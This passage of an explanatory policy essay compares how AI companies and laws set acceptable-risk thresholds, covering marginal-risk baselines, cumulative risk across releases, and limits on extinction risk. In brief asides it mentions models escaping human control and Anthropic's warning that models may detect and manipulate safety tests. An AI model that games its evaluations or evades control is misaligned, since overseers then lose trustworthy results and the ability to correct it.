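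Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses "critical capability levels", which it associates with a "heightened risk of severe harm". Stelling and colleagues point out that the framework defines neither term. An earlier version set one of the levels for AI research at a substantial acceleration over the 2020–2024 pace of progress, and gave a doubling as an example. The later version mentions only "historical rates", without specifying which years to use or how much acceleration would reach the level.

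Anthropic still uses a doubling for a similar threshold, and its experience suggests that a number helps less than one might hope. Part of the threshold requires AI progress to run at twice the previous rate, with automated research plausibly explaining much of the increase. Before July 2026, two assessors could have agreed on every measurement and still disagreed about whether a model had crossed the threshold if progress stayed constant only because automated research made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic then decided that this case would not count, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

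### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. xAI had given a figure for harm from misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Meta had described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. But a company that promises to prevent an outcome hasn't said whether it would release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing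 it.

These scores are harsh partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard and assessed public documents, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly. But they also gave credit for having a process even if the process might be poor. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in 2026. The low scores suggest that an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the companies accept too much risk, but they don't prove that the companies do.

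Vague wording also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Murray and colleagues observe that a prediction that risk will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than one that damage will rise tenfold. In its recommendations, Anthropic repeatedly asks whether someone would become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. One assessor might take this to mean a 10% increase and another a tenfold one.

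Experienced readers can even disagree about what a framework contains. Stelling and colleagues found no provision in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework for judging risk relative to competitors, and counted its appearance in September as a weakening. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traced the idea to the February version, where the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Both readings are reasonable, but teams that disagree about whether a rule is in a document will probably find it even harder to agree on whether a model breaks it.

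### Laws that define the harm but not its likelihood

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. For each serious risk, a company that signs must normally define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. The company must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and hold the model back if the risk is not acceptable. OpenAI's tiers follow this pattern.

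The code therefore requires each company to have acceptance criteria, but lets the company propose the level. This is a little like the early American rules on research, which relied on each board's judgement, except that those boards were judging someone else's work. European officials can question a company's reasoning, but two companies could still accept quite different risks and both give a well-written explanation.

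California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but sets no maximum probability for such an incident.

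New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

These definitions add up harm within a single incident but not across incidents, which is an unusual response to the aggregation objection. California's definition could cover a model that helped a terrorist kill 60 people at once, but not one that contributed to 10,000 suicides, one at a time, even if the deaths were certain. An everyday baseline for individual risk has the opposite weakness, because it can miss an incident that kills many people if each person's risk is small. A law could usefully combine the two.

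California law also gives developers an incentive to promise less in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer there can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

### Marginal risk and its rival baselines

Many of the company thresholds concern marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. This baseline is only the point from which assessors measure, whereas the commuter's yearly risk is supposed to be a level that AI must not exceed. Somebody therefore still has to decide how large an addition to allow.

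Companies can compare a model with several baselines. OpenAI's biological tier uses a world with the tools of 2021, which is close to having no modern AI. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons appears to use a world with the best models of 2023. A company can also compare a model with its own previous one, or with what its rivals already offer. Williams and colleagues found this last kind of comparison, stated or implied, in the frameworks of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

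The choice of baseline can determine whether a company may release a model. Suppose that a novice has a 1% chance of completing some step towards a biological weapon with a search engine, 4% with the best models of 2023, 10% with a rival's current model and 11% with a new model. The new model adds 10 percentage points over the search engine, 7 over the models of 2023 and 1 over the rival's model. A company that allowed an increase of up to 5 points could release the new model only if it used the rival's model as the baseline.

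Koessler and colleagues add that companies should express the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so a percentage alone is a poor measure of how much harm a model adds.

A company has good reason to consider its rivals' models. Suppose it spends heavily on a filter that stops its model from helping with cyberattacks, but anyone can download an equally capable model with no filter. Criminals will use the other model, so the filter may protect hardly anyone while it annoys honest customers. Hansson's test was to compare the options in the decision at hand, and the company doesn't have the option of removing its rival's model. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because researchers can compare people who have a model with people who don't, while nobody can run such a test for the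 total chance of a catastrophe.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses marginal risk to decide which dangers a framework should cover. If a model is no more effective than existing tools, that is a reason to leave the danger out. This keeps companies from spending time on instructions that anyone can find in a library.

However, a company would find it difficult to show that its own safeguards no longer matter. It must know what its rival's model can do, how well the rival's safeguards work, and whether weakening its own would really leave the total risk unchanged. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can know any of these things. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, and a rival may keep some safeguards secret.

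Whether the third condition holds depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to run, or may get more help from two models than from either alone. If the harm comes from bad health advice, a second careless company exposes more people to it. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

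A discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the post *marginal risk is bs*, brings out a stranger problem. One participant argued that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. The reply was to imagine three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause the disaster. The total risk is then

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

Without one of the developers, the total risk would be 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, even though its own model is 80% likely to cause the disaster. This marginal risk shrinks further as the other two developers' models become more dangerous.

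Courts have faced a similar puzzle. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to give him cancer. Avoiding any one of the mines would not have prevented his illness. Some courts would still hold every mine liable, which seems right, since otherwise nobody would count as having wronged him.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set conditions on using rivals' behaviour to justify taking a risk. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on this justification to go ahead, it must publish the comparison and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the justification plays a major role, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must both approve. OpenAI promised in 2025 that it would lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had released a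 dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do restrict the companies, but a company can meet all of them while the total risk keeps rising.

### How small additions build up

Suppose that without AI, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 10 in a million. Every company follows the same rule, which allows it to release a model if the model raises the current risk by no more than 10%. The first model raises the risk to 11 in a million. The next company measures from there and raises it to 12.1, and so on. The table compares this rule with one that lets each model add a fixed 1 in a million:

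| Releases | Yearly risk if each adds 10% to the current level | Yearly risk if each adds 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 1 | 11 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 10 | 26 in a million | 20 in a million |
| 20 | 67 in a million | 30 in a million |
| 40 | 453 in a million | 50 in a million |

Five companies that each released four models a year would reach the last row in two years. The risk would then be about 45 times its original level under the first rule and five times under the second, even though no company had broken its rule. If the limit were instead 1 in a million above the risk without AI, the first model would reach the limit and the second would exceed it.

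The example is simplified. Better vaccines or faster detection could reduce the danger while the models add to it, and some releases may add nothing. But companies that always used the latest rival model as their baseline would not notice whether the total danger was rising or falling.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Alaga and Chen distinguish two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by using the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the models together become unacceptably dangerous. Williams and colleagues call this gradual increase in risk a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons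 its safeguards and all the others follow.

Other industries use similar comparisons with less trouble. European transport has a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This works for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one. But when a new AI model is released, rival models often stay in use, and copies of a published model may circulate for years.

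Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. To follow the last recommendation, developers need a limit on total risk, which they can't get from marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline has another drawback, since it may make a company responsible for danger that others have already created. A cap on the whole industry's risk, divided among companies as in the European railway rule, would avoid this.

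### Limits on the chance of extinction

A few people have suggested such a cap for the worst outcome. The best-known figure is Compton's 3 in a million for igniting the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported it in 1959 after interviewing him, but the physicist Hans Bethe later disputed the story, so it isn't good evidence of how the bomb project made its decisions. As a cap, it would allow 24,600 expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive.

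Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a much lower limit for AI, a chance of extinction of about 1 in 100 million a year. Over a century that adds up to

100 × 1/100,000,000 = 1 in a million.

Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year is about 10,000 times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 a year in the driving comparison, and 115 times lower than the lowest of the upper bounds on natural extinction risk. It corresponds to 82 expected deaths a year. But if the typical AI researcher's estimate of 5% is right and we spread it evenly over a century, the risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 50,000 times Russell's limit.

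Both limits address the aggregation objection directly, because they concern the death of everyone. They also avoid the relativity objection, since all of humanity is at risk and nobody has to choose a reference group. But like an everyday baseline, either limit would have to cover all releases and all developers together.

It is harder to say why Russell's limit should be 1 in 100 million rather than ten times higher or lower. Kent, starting from radiation policy, arrived at about 1 in a quadrillion. Expert estimates also differ so widely that two assessors could not easily agree on whether a company had met any of these limits. Testing can't show that a risk is this low. A developer would need a very strong argument from the design of the system, which no company has for a frontier model. Russell's limit might still be useful to a regulator who wants to put the burden of proof on developers,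 because it shows how far present knowledge falls short.

### Failure rates that the public sets

An April 2026 proposal calls for acceptable failure rates to be set publicly rather than by each developer. One such rule could allow a model to give dangerous instructions in no more than 1 in 10,000 attempts to obtain them. Assessors would make the attempts and count the failures. By the same arithmetic as for deaths in driverless cars, 30,000 independent attempts without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit. Two assessors who used the same kinds of attempts should usually reach the same verdict, whereas under most company frameworks they might not.

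Applying the same tests to frontier AI thresholds first requires agreement on what to test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a frontier system can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and how it interacts with other systems. A 1 in 10,000 chance of success doesn't describe the risk from a criminal who has found a trick that works every time. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so a good result could come partly from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

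A failure rate is also a rate per use. If a model answers a billion questions a day and fails dangerously on one in a million, it fails dangerously 1,000 times a day. The regulator would have to lower the permitted rate as use grew, or limit the number of failures instead. Public failure rates therefore suit frequent, separate errors, such as wrong medical advice, much better than they suit an escape from human control that could happen only once.

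### The proposals side by side

The table puts the three questions to each proposal. The answers are judgements, and a few could reasonably go the other way.

| Proposal | Whose baseline? | Does it limit total and shared harm? | Would two assessors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company's choice | No | Unlikely; "intolerable" is undefined |
| Koessler and colleagues, 2024 | Left to regulators or companies; everyday risk is one option | It could, depending on what the limit covers | Only as far as they agree on the risk estimates |
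| Berkeley recommendations, 2025 | Often a world without the model | Not across companies | Sometimes, where experiments are possible |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 2023 models for new weapons; rivals in some decisions | It reports on total risk but sets no cap | Unlikely; it weighs risks against benefits |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2021 tools for biological weapons | It considers large incidents, but sets no cap across companies | Sometimes; the tiers are concrete but the judgement is "holistic" |
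| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Partly other public models | No | Unlikely; key terms are undefined |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Mostly the company's choice | Model by model, with no common cap | Sometimes; tiers must be measurable |
| California and New York laws | None | They define large shared harms but don't cap their likelihood | Often on the size of a harm, not on its likelihood |
| Public failure rates, April 2026 | The public's choice | Only if the rate allows for the amount of use | Probably, for failures that tests can reveal |
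| Compton's and Russell's limits | None; everyone is at risk | Yes for extinction, if one limit covers all developers | No |

Baselines set at a fixed date do best on the first question. If the comparison is with the tools of 2021, it is the same for people in rich and poor countries, and a company can't loosen the limit by pointing to a reckless rival. A fixed baseline resembles the absolute reading of minimal risk, whereas a baseline of rivals' models resembles the relative one, since it rises as those models become more dangerous. But a fixed baseline will become harder to measure, because fewer people will remember how hard a task was without AI, and researchers will struggle to find volunteers who work as people did in 2021.

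Most of the company frameworks fail on the second question because each company writes rules only for its own models. Anthropic acknowledges this and argues that only governance of the whole industry could solve the problem. But it also keeps the power to go ahead in the meantime, and a critic could fairly answer that the industry-wide risk is high partly because each company reasons this way.

Hardly any of these proposals use an everyday baseline. Koessler and colleagues list the risks of driving as one possible basis for a numerical limit, and MIRI's engineer used them only as a rough check on another industry's limits. The companies and legislatures compare AI with older technology or rival models, or they specify an amount of harm. They avoid the mistake of treating the risk people accept by commuting as permission to endanger everybody, but most still haven't said how much risk they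 would permit.
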